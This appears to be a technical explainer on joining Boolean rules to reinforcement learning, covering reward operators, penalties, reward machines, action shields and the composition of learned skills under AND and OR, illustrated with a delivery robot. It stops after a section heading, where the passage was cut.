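# Combining and constraining learned behaviour with Boolean logic: AND, OR and NOT over rewards, skills and actions

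## How rules can be joined to behaviour learned from reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Boolean logic joins statements that are either true or false with AND, OR and NOT. Researchers combine the two because a reward is a single number, while many instructions have several parts, such as "bring the coffee to the office, and stay out of the gallery". Whoever designs the reward has to combine those parts into that number. In their survey *Reinforcement Learning with Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, Yu, Ye and Zhuo (2023) describe this as hard for tasks with several objectives and constraints. They add that different reward functions can encode the same task, and the choice among them can strongly affect how well the trained agent performs.

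### A delivery robot and its rewards

A delivery robot works in a building whose six rooms connect in a ring. Going clockwise, they are the kitchen, the gallery, the office, the lobby, the storeroom and the mailroom. A state describes the situation at one moment, here just the room the robot is in. An action is a choice open to the robot, here to move one room clockwise or anticlockwise. After each action the robot receives a reward of 1 if it entered the office, which ends the run, and 0 otherwise. A policy maps each state to an action, for example "in the kitchen, go clockwise".

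Reward measures a single step, while the value function measures the total future reward the agent can expect from a state onwards. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* that a state with little immediate reward can still have a high value, because it usually leads to states with high rewards. Designers commonly discount later rewards, for example by a factor of 0.9 for each step of delay. With that discount, a robot in the gallery is one move from a reward of 1, so the gallery's value is 1. The kitchen is one move further away, so its value is 0.9. The mailroom is three moves from the office in either direction, so its value is 0.81.

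A Q-function gives the same quantity for a state together with a first action. In a deterministic environment, where an action always has the same result, the Q-values of the best policy obey a simple equation:

Q(s, a) = r + 0.9 × (the highest Q-value available in the next state)

Here s is the state, a is the action and r is the immediate reward. For the kitchen, going clockwise gives 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and going anticlockwise gives 0 + 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729. Once the robot has these Q-values, it needs no map, because it takes the action with the higher Q-value in each room.

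The robot has to learn the numbers first. Q-learning, a standard method, starts with a table of zeros. After every move, the robot shifts the entry for that move part of the way, say half, towards the reward it received plus 0.9 times the best entry for the room it reached. The first time the robot moves from the gallery into the office, the entry for that move rises from 0 to 0.5. The next time it moves from the kitchen to the gallery, the entry for that move rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225, although the move itself earned no reward. Value spreads backwards from the office in this way, room by room. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, note that such a table converges to an optimal policy in the limit if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. Large problems need a neural network instead of a table, and the guarantee no longer holds.

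### Propositions and the Boolean operators

A proposition is a statement that is true or false of a state, such as "the robot is in the kitchen". A labelling function determines which propositions are true in a state. Labelling is easy in a simulator. *SpecRLBench* (Guo, İşik and colleagues, 2026), a set of test environments for agents that follow formal rules, compares the robot's position with marked regions in navigation tasks and uses contact information in robot-arm tasks. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) defines the labelling function as "perfect" and requires the labels to keep enough information to determine the reward and the end of the task. Outside a simulator, the labelling function may have to determine from a camera image whether a cup holds coffee. Yu and colleagues observe that much of the work on learning task descriptions from experience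 assumes noise-free detectors, which are hard to obtain.

The propositions "staffed" (someone works here) and "public" (visitors may enter) can each be true or false of a room. The table lists every combination and the rooms where it occurs.

| Room | Staffed | Public | Staffed AND public | Staffed OR public | NOT staffed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | true | true | true | true | false |
| Kitchen, mailroom | true | false | false | true | false |
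| Gallery, lobby | false | true | false | true | true |
| Storeroom | false | false | false | false | true |

OR is inclusive: the office satisfies "staffed OR public" although it is both.

The columns also pick out sets of rooms. AND leaves the rooms that belong to both sets, OR collects the rooms that belong to at least one, and NOT takes all the others. A Boolean algebra is any collection of objects with three operations that obey the same laws as these. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Mathematics of Boolean Algebra* gives a convenient fact about them: an equation holds in every Boolean algebra exactly when it holds for the two values true and false. A truth table is therefore enough to check a law. Three laws matter most for learned behaviour:

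- A AND A = A. Stating a rule twice changes nothing.
- A AND B = B AND A, and likewise for OR. Order does not matter.
- A AND NOT A = false. Nothing can satisfy a rule and its negation at once.

Learning agents work with numbers, and the laws of Boolean logic show whether an arithmetic operation is a fair substitute for a logical operator. Suppose a rule scores 1 when it is kept, and a designer adds scores to express AND. A rule accidentally listed twice then scores 2 and outweighs the others. Taking the smaller of the two scores avoids this, since the smaller of 1 and 1 is still 1. The order of terms doesn't change the meaning of AND, so "coffee AND office" cannot mean "first the coffee, then the office". Such instructions need temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until".

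### Four places where a rule can enter

Suppose the building manager wants the robot to reach the office without entering the gallery, which holds a fragile vase. The rule is "office AND NOT gallery", and an engineer can add it at four points.

One place to apply a rule is the reward used in training. The robot might earn 1 for reaching the office and lose some reward for entering the gallery. In *A Policy Search Method For Temporal Logic Specified Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Li, Ma and Belta (2017) automatically translate a temporal logic formula into a function that measures how well a whole path satisfies it, and the agent learns from that measure. The engineer fixes the formula and its translation into a number before training, and the agent learns the entire policy.

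An engineer can also apply logic to the values of skills that the robot already has. Suppose it has learned separately to go to a staffed room and to go to a public room, and only the office is both. Going to the office is then the AND of the two tasks. Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman (2020), in *A Boolean Task Algebra For Reinforcement Learning*, show that for a restricted class of tasks an agent can solve the composed task with no further training by taking the smaller of two suitably stored values for AND and the larger for OR. The engineer fixes the base tasks and the operations that combine their values, and the agent learns the values.

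A third possibility is a memory that tracks events. For example, a robot in the mailroom might be told to "fetch coffee from the kitchen, then go to the office, and never enter the gallery". It should go clockwise to the kitchen if it doesn't have the coffee yet, but the other way, through the storeroom and the lobby, to the office if it does. A policy that depends only on the room can't be right in both cases.

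Toro Icarte and colleagues solve this with a reward machine, a small automaton that runs alongside the environment. In their example, an agent in an office must fetch coffee without stepping on decorations. The machine stays in its first memory state until the agent reaches the coffee, then moves to a second. In the second state, the task ends with a reward of 1 when "office AND NOT decoration" is true. Stepping on a decoration at any time ends the task with no reward. The agent chooses its action from the pair of environment state and memory state. The engineer fixes the memory states, transitions and rewards, and the agent learns what to do in each pair. Because the machine also issues the reward, this method overlaps with writing the rule into the reward, but it adds a record of the past.

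The last place to apply a rule is in a filter on actions. In the kitchen, the filter removes "clockwise", so the robot goes anticlockwise whatever its Q-values are. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) calls such a filter a shield. A shield can either give the agent a list of safe actions before each choice or correct an unsafe choice afterwards. The engineer specifies the rule and a coarse model of how the environment can respond, and the agent learns which of the permitted actions earns the most reward.

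Where a rule is applied makes a measurable difference, even when the rule stays the same. In *Managing Action Preconditions in Neuro-Symbolic RL*, Oswald, Deuser and Bräunl (2026) wrote Boolean conditions for actions that change the world. For instance, a gripper may grasp only if its fingers are open AND it is NOT holding anything AND it has reached the block. They applied such conditions at three different points and tested each version in a simulated maze with a locked door and a hidden key.

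| Where the conditions enter | Success in the maze |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (ordinary training) | 88.8% |
| A filter applied only after training | 90.0% |
| A filter applied during training and afterwards | 98.2% |
| A network trained to imitate the conditions | 93.8% |

Only the filter that was active throughout beat ordinary training by more than the spread between runs. Part of its gain came from carrying out a permitted action automatically as soon as the conditions held, rather than from forbidding actions, so the robot only had to learn to navigate. On a second task, picking up a block with a robot arm, ordinary training already succeeded about 97% of the time. No version had a higher success rate in the end, though two reached that level about twice as fast.

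Either filter blocks every covered action while its conditions are false, provided that the conditions and the labels are correct. The success rates don't measure this guarantee. The network that imitates the conditions scored higher in the maze than the filter added after training, but it lacks the guarantee because its learned copy can differ from the original.

### Most reward, rule satisfied, intention met

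People who call a trained agent "correct" or "optimal" may mean any of three separate things: that it succeeded in training, that it obeys a rule, or that the rule was the right one.

A reward-maximising policy is optimal only for the reward the engineer wrote down. If the robot loses 0.1 for entering the gallery, the clockwise route from the kitchen is now worth −0.1 + 0.9 = 0.8, and the long way round is still worth 0.729, so the best policy crosses the gallery every time. If the penalty is 0.2, the clockwise route is worth only 0.7, and the best policy goes round. The rule is the same in both cases, but the best policy avoids the gallery only if the penalty exceeds 0.171, a threshold that depends on the discount and the length of the detour.

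Maximising reward and satisfying a rule are different goals, but the literature calls a policy "optimal" for either. Guo and colleagues define an optimal policy in ordinary reinforcement learning as one that maximises expected discounted reward. For an agent with a formula to follow, they define it as one that maximises the probability of satisfying the formula. In 2021, *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* reported that no known learning algorithm was guaranteed to converge to the policy most likely to satisfy a temporal formula, and that no one had proved such an algorithm impossible. *Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees* (2023) attributed the difficulty to deciding when, where and how much reward to give. It proposed a reward structure and a discounting scheme meant to make the policy that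 maximises reward also the one most likely to satisfy the formula.

Even the policy most likely to satisfy a rule may break it. Suppose the environment is stochastic because the robot's motor fails and sends one move in ten the wrong way. A robot that starts in the kitchen and always heads for the office by the long route then reaches it without entering the gallery about 89% of the time, and no policy does better. A filter does not help either, because both actions in the kitchen could lead to the gallery. Whether the rule counts as satisfied also depends on the labels. If the labelling function marks the gallery as the lobby, the rule can count as satisfied while the robot stands next to the vase.

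Finally, a rule may not match what people meant. If the manager moves the vase to the lobby and nobody updates the rule, the robot can go the long way round, earn the full reward, obey "office AND NOT gallery", and still knock over the vase. Guo and colleagues prefer formal rules to instructions in ordinary language because ordinary language can be ambiguous. A formula leaves no doubt about what to check, which makes mistakes easier to find, but the person who writes it can still get it wrong. For example, someone who asks for "coffee or mail" may want only one of them, but the Boolean OR also accepts both.

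A mechanism can support one of these three claims and leave the other two open. For each place where logic can enter (the reward, the learned values, the memory and the filter), we therefore need to ask which claim it supports and what must be true of the environment, the labels and the training for it to do so.

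## Writing a rule into the reward: sums, products, minima and penalties

An engineer who writes several rules into the reward has to combine their scores into one number. Suppose each run of the delivery robot gets a score between 0 and 1 on each of three rules: arrive on time, use little power, and keep away from the vase. Behaviour X takes the quick route past the vase and scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. Behaviour Y scores 0.6 on every rule. Which behaviour gets the higher reward depends on the operator used to combine the scores.

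| Operator | X | Y | Higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.633 | 0.6 | X |
| Minimum | 0.1 | 0.6 | Y |
| Product | 0.081 | 0.216 | Y |

With a mean or a sum, a high score on one rule can make up for a low score on another. X scores 0.3 higher than Y on each of two rules, which outweighs its 0.5 lower score on the vase rule. The engineer can give the vase rule more weight, but "on time AND low power AND clear of the vase" contains no weights, so the outcome then depends on the engineer's choice as well as the formula.

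The minimum rules out such trades, but it gives a learning signal only for the lowest-scoring rule. If X's punctuality improves from 0.9 to 1, its reward stays at 0.1. Y has three rules tied for the lowest score, so its reward rises only if all three improve at once.

The product changes with every rule's score as long as none of them is zero. If the vase rule scores 0, better punctuality doesn't change the reward. If two rules score 0, the agent has to improve both before it gets any reward. The product also breaks the law that A AND A = A, because a rule that scores 0.6 contributes 0.36 if someone states it twice.

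### Fuzzy logic and its derivatives

Fuzzy logic allows degrees of truth between 0 and 1. Its AND operators must meet four conditions: order doesn't matter, grouping doesn't matter, raising an input never lowers the result, and combining a score with 1 leaves it unchanged. The minimum, the product and an operator named after the logician Jan Łukasiewicz all meet them. NOT a is usually 1 − a, and OR then follows from AND, since "a or b" means "not both false".

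| Operator | a AND b | a OR b | A AND A, for A = 0.6 | A AND NOT A, for A = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | min(a, b) | max(a, b) | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Product | a × b | a + b − a × b | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Łukasiewicz | max(a + b − 1, 0) | min(a + b, 1) | 0.2 | 0 |

Boolean logic requires 0.6 in the fourth column and 0 in the fifth, and no row has both.

*Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen, 2020) examines the derivatives of fuzzy logic operators to find out which operators suit neural networks. A derivative measures how fast the result rises as one input rises, and training by gradient descent changes a network in proportion to it. Where the derivative is zero, the network learns nothing from that input.

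The Łukasiewicz operator does badly on this test. With n rules, its derivative is non-zero only if the scores add up to more than n − 1. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) gives the same condition. Van Krieken and colleagues prove that only 1/n! of possible inputs meet it, which is one in six for three rules and about one in 3.6 million for ten. Behaviours X and Y both score 0 under this operator, so there is no signal to improve either.

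For the product, the derivative with respect to one score is the product of the others. X therefore gets a strong signal on the vase rule (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) and a weak one on the other two (0.09 each), which is sensible. But if all three scores were 0.1, every derivative would be 0.01, so the signal is weakest when the rules are furthest from being kept. Taking the logarithm of the product solves this, because the derivative becomes 1 divided by the score, which is 10 for X's vase rule and about 1.1 for the others. Logarithms also keep the product of many small numbers from shrinking below what a computer can represent. However, *logLTN* (2023) points out that a system mixing ordinary and logarithmic operators cannot handle some formulas, such as "everything is P, or everything is Q".

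The minimum sends a full-strength signal to one input and none to the rest, so learning can get stuck. One example is "(A or B) and (not A or C)", where A, B and C start with scores of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. If "and" is the minimum and "or" is the maximum, training raises A until it exceeds 0.5. The second bracket then scores lower than the first, so training pushes A back down. B and C never receive a signal, although raising either could satisfy the formula. From random starting scores, gradient training found a full solution 88.8% of the time.

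A compromise is to average the errors after raising them to a power:

score = 1 − (average of (1 − x)^p)^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is the ordinary mean, and as p grows it approaches the minimum. With p = 2, X scores 0.474 and Y scores 0.6, so Y now ranks higher, and every rule that is not yet perfectly satisfied still gets a signal. But the formula is no longer a fuzzy AND, because the result now depends on how the rules are grouped. Van Krieken and colleagues similarly found, when training networks on partly labelled data, that the combinations that gave the best learning results did not satisfy the usual logical laws.

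A reinforcement learning agent usually has no derivative of its reward, so it tries different behaviour and compares the results. A flat region in the reward still hinders learning, because better behaviour there earns no more than worse behaviour.

### Proofs that the desired properties conflict

Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020), in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*, studied this problem for agents trained by trial and error. They used robustness scores, which are positive when a path satisfies a formula and negative when it violates it. They call it "shadowing" when the lowest score hides an improvement in another, and they list properties that an AND operator should have to avoid it:

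- Soundness: the result is positive if every score is positive, and negative if any score is negative.
- Idempotence: combining equal scores returns that score, as in A AND A = A.
- Smoothness: the result has no sudden jumps or kinks.
- Shadow-lifting: when all scores are equal and not zero, raising any one of them raises the result.

They prove that no operator can be sound, idempotent and smooth everywhere. Suppose one score is 0 and the other is positive. A sound and continuous operator must return 0, because its result changes sign when the first score does. So if both scores start at 0, raising only one of them leaves the result at 0. For a smooth operator, the effect of a tiny rise in both scores is the sum of the two separate effects, which is also zero. But idempotence requires two scores of 0.01 to give 0.01.

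Shadow-lifting conflicts with free grouping when the operator is also idempotent. For example, the scores 0.6, 0.6, 0.61 and the scores 0.6, 0.61, 0.61 both reduce to 0.6 and 0.61 if the equal pair in each list is merged first. Free grouping allows this merge, so both lists must get the same result. But shadow-lifting should give the second list a higher result, because one of its scores is higher. *Taming Differentiable Logics with Coq Formalisation* (2024) compares known operators on these properties, and each operator lacks at least one.

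| AND operator | Stating a rule twice changes nothing | Grouping doesn't matter | Shadow-lifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | yes | yes | no |
| Product | no | yes | yes |
| Łukasiewicz | no | yes | no |
| Varnai and Dimarogonas | yes | no | yes |

Varnai and Dimarogonas propose a weighted average in which the lowest score, m, counts most. When all scores are positive, a score ρ gets the weight e^(−ν(ρ − m)/m), and a larger ν brings the result closer to the minimum. If any score is negative, a similar formula keeps the result negative. Shadow-lifting holds where the scores are equal, but it fades quickly as they spread. With ν = 3, the value used in the experiments, X's two scores of 0.9 get weights of about 4 × 10⁻¹¹, so the result is practically the minimum.

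It can also reduce the agent's reward for getting better at a rule. They show that this is unavoidable for any operator with all their properties, which also include that the result must lie between the lowest and highest scores and scale with them. Suppose one rule's score stays at −1. As the other's score rises from −1 to −0.5, the result improves from −1 to about −0.93, but as that score rises further to 1, the result falls back to nearly −1.

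They tested the operator on a simulated robot that had to keep returning to two nearby regions, with 25 runs for each setting. In successful runs, the robot satisfied the task 20–25% sooner with the new operator than with the minimum. When a controller guided the robot at least weakly in the right direction, both operators succeeded every time. Without guidance, the minimum succeeded in 84% of runs and the new operator in 60%. This difference of six runs on one small task shows that faster learning may reduce reliability, but doesn't establish how often.

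Two papers from 2026 strengthen the theory behind these operators, though both concern training neural networks to meet specifications rather than reward. In *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory*, Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2026) formalised six families of operators in the proof assistant Rocq. They found and fixed errors in the literature and supplied missing parts of the shadow-lifting proofs.

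Capucci, Atkey and colleagues (2026), in *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic*, instead allow a small, adjustable breach of idempotence. For positive scores, their AND is (a^(−p) + b^(−p))^(−1/p). Both inputs always get a signal, and the result approaches the minimum as p grows. A score of 0.6 stated twice becomes 0.3 with p = 1 but 0.56 with p = 10. Earlier guarantees that a network satisfies its specification typically held only when the training loss was exactly zero, which never happens in practice. The paper's theorem links every value of the loss to a degree of satisfaction, but it covers only formulas without "for all" or "there exists". In an experimental study the paper cites, none of the most popular logics of this kind reliably turned a low loss into good results from a formal verifier.

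### Penalties, constraints and priorities

Often one rule matters more than the rest and should not be averaged with them. The engineer can instead subtract a penalty for each violation, set a limit on violations, or give the rule strict priority over the task. Suppose the robot can follow three delivery plans.

| Plan | Deliveries a day | Chance of entering the gallery | Deliveries minus a penalty of 100 per entry |
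|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0% | 10 |
| B | 14 | 1% | 13 |
| C | 20 | 5% | 15 |

With a penalty of 100, plan C is best. With a limit of 1%, plan B is best. With strict priority for avoiding the gallery, the robot chooses plan A, even if A meant making only one delivery. A penalty between 150 and 400 would also select B, and one above 400 would select A, but the engineer must know all three plans in advance to work out those thresholds.

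For rules that the agent must never break, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, prove that a large enough penalty always exists. Above a finite threshold, every reward-maximising policy avoids failure from any state where that is still possible. It also earns as much task reward as any safe policy can, and raising the penalty further changes neither result. The proof assumes that actions have fixed results, that rewards are bounded, and that once failure has become inevitable it arrives within some maximum number of steps, T. For an agent that acts in separate steps, the following penalty is enough:

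p* = [ R × (1 − γ^(T+1)) / (1 − γ) + (R_out − R_in) / γ − V_min ] / γ^T

Here γ is the discount factor and R is the highest reward per step available once failure is inevitable. V_min is the lowest value, under the best safe policy, of any state from which the agent can still stay safe. R_out is the highest reward for an action that makes failure inevitable, and R_in is the lowest reward for an action that keeps the agent safe. The first term in the brackets is therefore the most reward an agent can still collect once failure is inevitable, and the penalty has to outweigh it.

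The division by γ^T matters most in practice. With a discount of 0.9, a penalty that arrives 10 steps after the fatal mistake shrinks to about a third of its size, and one that arrives 50 steps after it shrinks to 1/194. If the engineer can detect the mistake itself and penalise it immediately, a far smaller penalty is enough.

The penalty needed to prevent failure also depends on the task reward. Massiani and colleagues simulated a satellite that fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range. When the only reward was 1 for reaching a stable orbit, any penalty above zero was enough. When they rewarded the satellite for being near the right altitude at any speed, it could collect reward while already heading for failure, and the necessary penalty rose to 111. Discouraging high speeds and thruster use made safe states less rewarding, which raised the necessary penalty to 136.

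Massiani and colleagues warn that very large penalties can lead to poor exploration and numerical trouble, even if larger penalties are always safe in theory. Early in training, most attempts at a hard task fail. An agent that loses 1,000 each time may settle for doing nothing, which carries no penalty, before it has ever completed the task. A neural network must also represent −1,000 for failure and 1 for success with the same parameters, and a 1% error in the first number is ten times the second. The best choice is therefore the smallest penalty that still enforces the rule. Some algorithms approach it by adjusting the penalty during training.

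The guarantee fails once the engineer permits some risk. In one of the paper's examples, an agent can stay where it is for no reward or take a rewarding action that leads to failure, and the best policy within the permitted risk takes the action 10% of the time. With a penalty below 10, the agent always takes the action, and with a penalty above 10, it never does. At exactly 10, every probability of taking it scores the same, so the agent has no incentive to choose 10%. Constrained optimisation sets the risk limit explicitly, but many of its algorithms adjust a penalty internally and can have the same problem. They also don't always perform better in practice, and Massiani and colleagues mention a benchmark of safety tasks in which penalty methods outperformed several of them. It is an open question whether a finite penalty still guarantees safety when a neural network represents the values.

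Strict priorities can order many rules, for example "never harm a person" above "limit damage" above the task. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Alignment via Boolean Task Algebras and Team Morality Chains* (Rosen, 2026) calls such a list a morality chain. Penalties and limits do not directly represent this ordering, and in MoralityGym, a set of environments built around such chains, standard methods struggled with it even when the task itself was simple. Rosen is now working out how large the weights in an ordinary reward must be to enforce the order. Such weights exist for deterministic policies in a finite environment. There are only finitely many of these policies, so there is a smallest gap between two different scores on the top rule, and a large enough weight makes that gap outweigh any difference on the lower priorities. If the agent may also act at random, the gaps can be arbitrarily small,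 and no weight is large enough to get every comparison right.

### What a reward for single states and actions cannot express

The trouble with random policies is part of a general limit. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, ask when a single reward that depends only on the current state and action can rank all policies in the same way as an objective that combines several reward functions. They prove that it can do so only if the objective ranks policies by a weighted sum of the total from each reward function. Apart from degenerate cases, no such reward reproduces ranking by the worst total, by strict priority, or by the rule "maximise one total once the other reaches a threshold".

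A small example shows why the minimum can't be written as a weighted sum. One policy earns 1 on the first rule and 0 on the second, another earns 0 and 1, and a third picks between them by coin toss, averaging 0.5 on each rule. Judged by the lower of its two averages, the third policy is best, with 0.5 against 0 for the others. But in any weighted sum its score is halfway between theirs, so it can never beat both.

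The same case shows that "take the minimum" is ambiguous. If the engineer takes the minimum for each finished run and then averages, the coin-tosser gets 0, because every run breaks one of the rules. The minimum of the averages and the average of the minima are different goals, and an engineer who wants both rules kept in the same run needs the second.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, find a similar limit in a different way. They define a task as a set of acceptable policies and ask whether some reward makes all of them optimal and all others worse. One of their counterexamples is an exclusive "or". In a version with the delivery robot, the robot visits the kitchen and then the mailroom, and puts a parcel on the left or right shelf in each. The manager wants one parcel on a left shelf and the other on a right shelf. The total reward is one number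 for the kitchen choice plus another for the mailroom choice. Left-right and right-left together therefore earn as much as left-left and right-right together, since each pair contains every choice once. Whatever numbers the engineer picks, the two acceptable policies cannot both earn more than both unacceptable ones. A reward could express the task if the state also recorded which shelf the robot had used in the kitchen.

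Such tasks are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting some of the sets had no matching reward. For a finite and fully known environment, a linear program can efficiently find a suitable reward or show that none exists. The answer may not carry over to other environments, because a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments without having a single reward that works in both.

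These results are about ranking policies or singling out a set of them. Skalse and Abate show that for any one deterministic policy, some reward makes it optimal, but this is little help to an engineer who doesn't know the policy in advance. They also argue that the ranking itself matters, because training in a complex environment rarely reaches the optimum, and a reward that ranks imperfect policies wrongly can lead the agent to a bad one.

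An agent can still learn many of these tasks if the algorithm keeps the totals separate and combines them outside the reward. Specialised algorithms exist for strict priorities and thresholds. For any smooth combination, such as a softened minimum, Skalse and Abate suggest estimating each total separately and changing the policy in the direction that most improves the combined score. They sketch this method but leave its development to later work.

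## Why separately learned skills combine easily under OR and badly under AND

With ten base tasks, there are 1,013 ways to pick two or more of them and join them with AND. An engineer who writes a separate reward for each combination has to train the agent 1,013 times. Training ten skills and combining their learned values would take far less training. In a deterministic environment, this can give exact answers for OR, but it generally does not for AND.

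### The best path for each task and the best path for both

In a deterministic environment, a fixed sequence of actions always produces the same path. Suppose each path gets a score on task A and a score on task B when it ends. Training on each task alone finds the highest score that any path gets on that task. We can then ask whether these two highest scores are enough to work out the best score on a composed task.

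For OR, a path's score is the larger of its two scores. The best path for "A OR B" therefore has the largest number in the whole list of scores, and it makes no difference whether we search path by path or task by task:

best of max(A, B) = max(best A, best B)

For AND, a path's score is the smaller of its two scores. That can't exceed the best A-score or the best B-score, so:

best of min(A, B) ≤ min(best A, best B)

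The two sides can differ because the best A-score and the best B-score may belong to different paths.

| Path | A | B | A OR B | A AND B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Right | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Best available | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each skill has a value of 1 here. Taking the larger value is correct for OR, but taking the smaller value for AND gives 1, when the correct value is 0.

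An agent that relies on the smaller value can get stuck. Suppose the delivery robot stands at a junction in a second building. A fork is one move east, with a staffed kitchen on one side and a public gallery on the other. An office that is both staffed and public is three moves west. Entering any of these rooms ends the run, and the discount is 0.9.

| First move | Q-value, "staffed" | Q-value, "public" | Smaller of the two | True value of "staffed AND public" |
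|---|---|---|---|---|
| East | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.656 |
| West | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

The robot goes east, because 0.9 is more than 0.81. At the fork, each room has a value of 0 on one of the tasks, while turning back has a value of 0.81 on both. So the robot returns to the junction, goes east again, and never reaches the office.

The Q-values record how good the best ending is but not which room it is in. Nangue Tasse and colleagues later solved this problem for a restricted class of tasks by using extended value functions, which store a separate value for every possible goal.

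### Exact formulas for OR

In *Compositionality of optimal control laws*, Todorov (2009) derived an exact rule for a special class of control problems. Each system in this class has passive dynamics, the probabilities of moving to each next state without control. A controller can change these probabilities, but larger changes incur a larger cost. Each state x also has a running cost q(x), and each state where the task can end has a final cost.

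Let v(x) be the lowest expected total cost from state x. The usual equation for v contains a minimum over all possible controls, which makes it hard to solve. Todorov replaced v with a "desirability", z(x) = e^(−v(x)), and the minimum disappears:

z(x) = e^(−q(x)) × (average z of the next state under the passive dynamics)

This equation is linear, so a weighted sum of solutions is another solution. If two tasks differ only in their final costs f₁ and f₂, then adding their desirabilities solves a third task exactly. Its final cost is:

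f = −log(w₁e^(−f₁) + w₂e^(−f₂))

This is a soft version of OR. With weights of 0.5, an ending with a cost of 0 in one task and 10 in the other has a cost of only 0.69 in the composed task, whereas the average of the two is 5. AND has no matching rule, because adding the final costs would multiply the desirabilities, and the product of two solutions to a linear equation is generally not a solution.

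Todorov tested the rule on a simulated two-joint arm with about 20 million states, combining the controllers for two targets. The hand moved to one target or the other depending on where it started, and it could switch targets if something pushed it on the way.

The method requires the passive dynamics in advance, which limits it to small problems. Van Niekerk, James and colleagues (2019), in *Composing Value Functions in Reinforcement Learning*, extended it to agents that learn by trial and error. Their agents pay a penalty for departing from a reference policy, and a temperature τ sets the size of the penalty. The Q-function for "task 1 OR task 2" is then:

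Q = τ log(w₁e^(Q₁/τ) + w₂e^(Q₂/τ))

The weights add up to 1. As τ falls to zero, the penalty vanishes, the weights stop mattering, and the formula reduces to the larger of Q₁ and Q₂. The proof assumes that the environment is deterministic, that the tasks share their dynamics and final states, and that their rewards differ only in those final states. A counterexample shows that the rule can fail when actions have random outcomes.

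Van Niekerk and colleagues tested the formula in a video game with six objects in two shapes and three colours. They trained a separate neural network for each base task, using screen images and 1.5 million steps of play. When they combined the "collect a purple object" and "collect a blue object" values by taking the larger, the agent needed no further training to take the shortest path to any object of either colour. They also observed informally that it was difficult to train one network directly on such a task. The agent wandered when its behaviour was too random and settled on one kind of object when it wasn't random enough.

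### Averaging Q-functions to approximate AND

Haarnoja, Pong and colleagues (2018) argue in *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* that AND is more useful than OR for robots. A robot told to "reach the target or avoid the obstacle" can satisfy the instruction by staying where it is, since that avoids the obstacle. They approximated AND by averaging the Q-functions of separately trained skills.

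The skills need to be trained in a particular way. Ordinary training produces one best action in each state and gives no reason to keep alternatives. Haarnoja and colleagues therefore rewarded the agent for randomness as well as for success. The resulting "soft" Q-function obeys these equations, in which γ is the discount factor:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (expected V of the next state)

V(s) = α log(sum of e^(Q(s, a)/α) over all actions a)

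The temperature α sets how much randomness counts relative to reward. The agent picks each action with probability proportional to e^(Q/α), so it picks equally good actions equally often.

Averaging two soft Q-functions multiplies the two policies together. The probability of each action becomes proportional to the square root of the product of its two original probabilities, as in this example:

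| Action | Skill 1 | Skill 2 | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 49% | 2% | 14% |
| Straight on | 49% | 49% | 71% |
| Right | 2% | 49% | 14% |

"Straight on" is the only action that suits both skills, although neither ranks it above every other action. If each skill had kept only one action, skill 1 might have kept "left" and skill 2 "right", and combining them could not have produced "straight on".

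The averaged Q-function is not exact even for the average of the two rewards. Like the smaller value at the junction, it assumes that the agent can achieve the best outcome for both tasks at once. Haarnoja and colleagues prove that it is never too low, and that it is too high by at most C. With α = 1, their proof gives:

C(s, a) = γ × expected [ d(next state) + highest C available there ]

d(s) = −log(sum over actions of √(π₁ × π₂))

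Here π₁ and π₂ are the probabilities that the two skills give to an action, and d is half the Rényi divergence of order ½, a standard measure of disagreement. (The theorem as stated leaves out the factor of ½, which makes the bound looser but still true.) If the skills have identical policies, d is 0. In the table above, d is 0.37. If d had that value in every state and the discount were 0.9, the average could be too high by up to 3.4. Two different deterministic policies have no action in common, so d is infinite and the bound is useless.

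A second theorem bounds how much reward the agent loses by following the averaged values. Haarnoja and colleagues call this bound "likely quite loose", and their experiments support that. A simulated arm had to push a cylinder to a point on a table, with one skill trained for the left-right position and another for the near-far position. For three target points, the combined soft skills left the cylinder 0.11, 0.09 and 0.15 units away on average, against 0.11, 0.12 and 0.18 for skills trained directly on each point, differences well within the spread of the results. Combining deterministic skills, for which the bound gives no guarantee, also worked reasonably well, with errors of 0.19, 0.12 and 0.09.

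They also taught a real robot arm to stack Lego blocks, then placed an obstacle in its way and ran each policy ten times.

| Policy | Successful stackings out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Avoid the obstacle | 0 |
| Stack the blocks | 3, with a collision every time |
| Average of the two | 10, with no collisions |

The result is impressive given that the combination needed no new experience on the robot. But the avoidance skill had also been trained with a reward for moving towards the target block, so the two skills already took much of the same route, and the obstacle was always in the same place.

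### Where averaging fails, and what it costs to correct it

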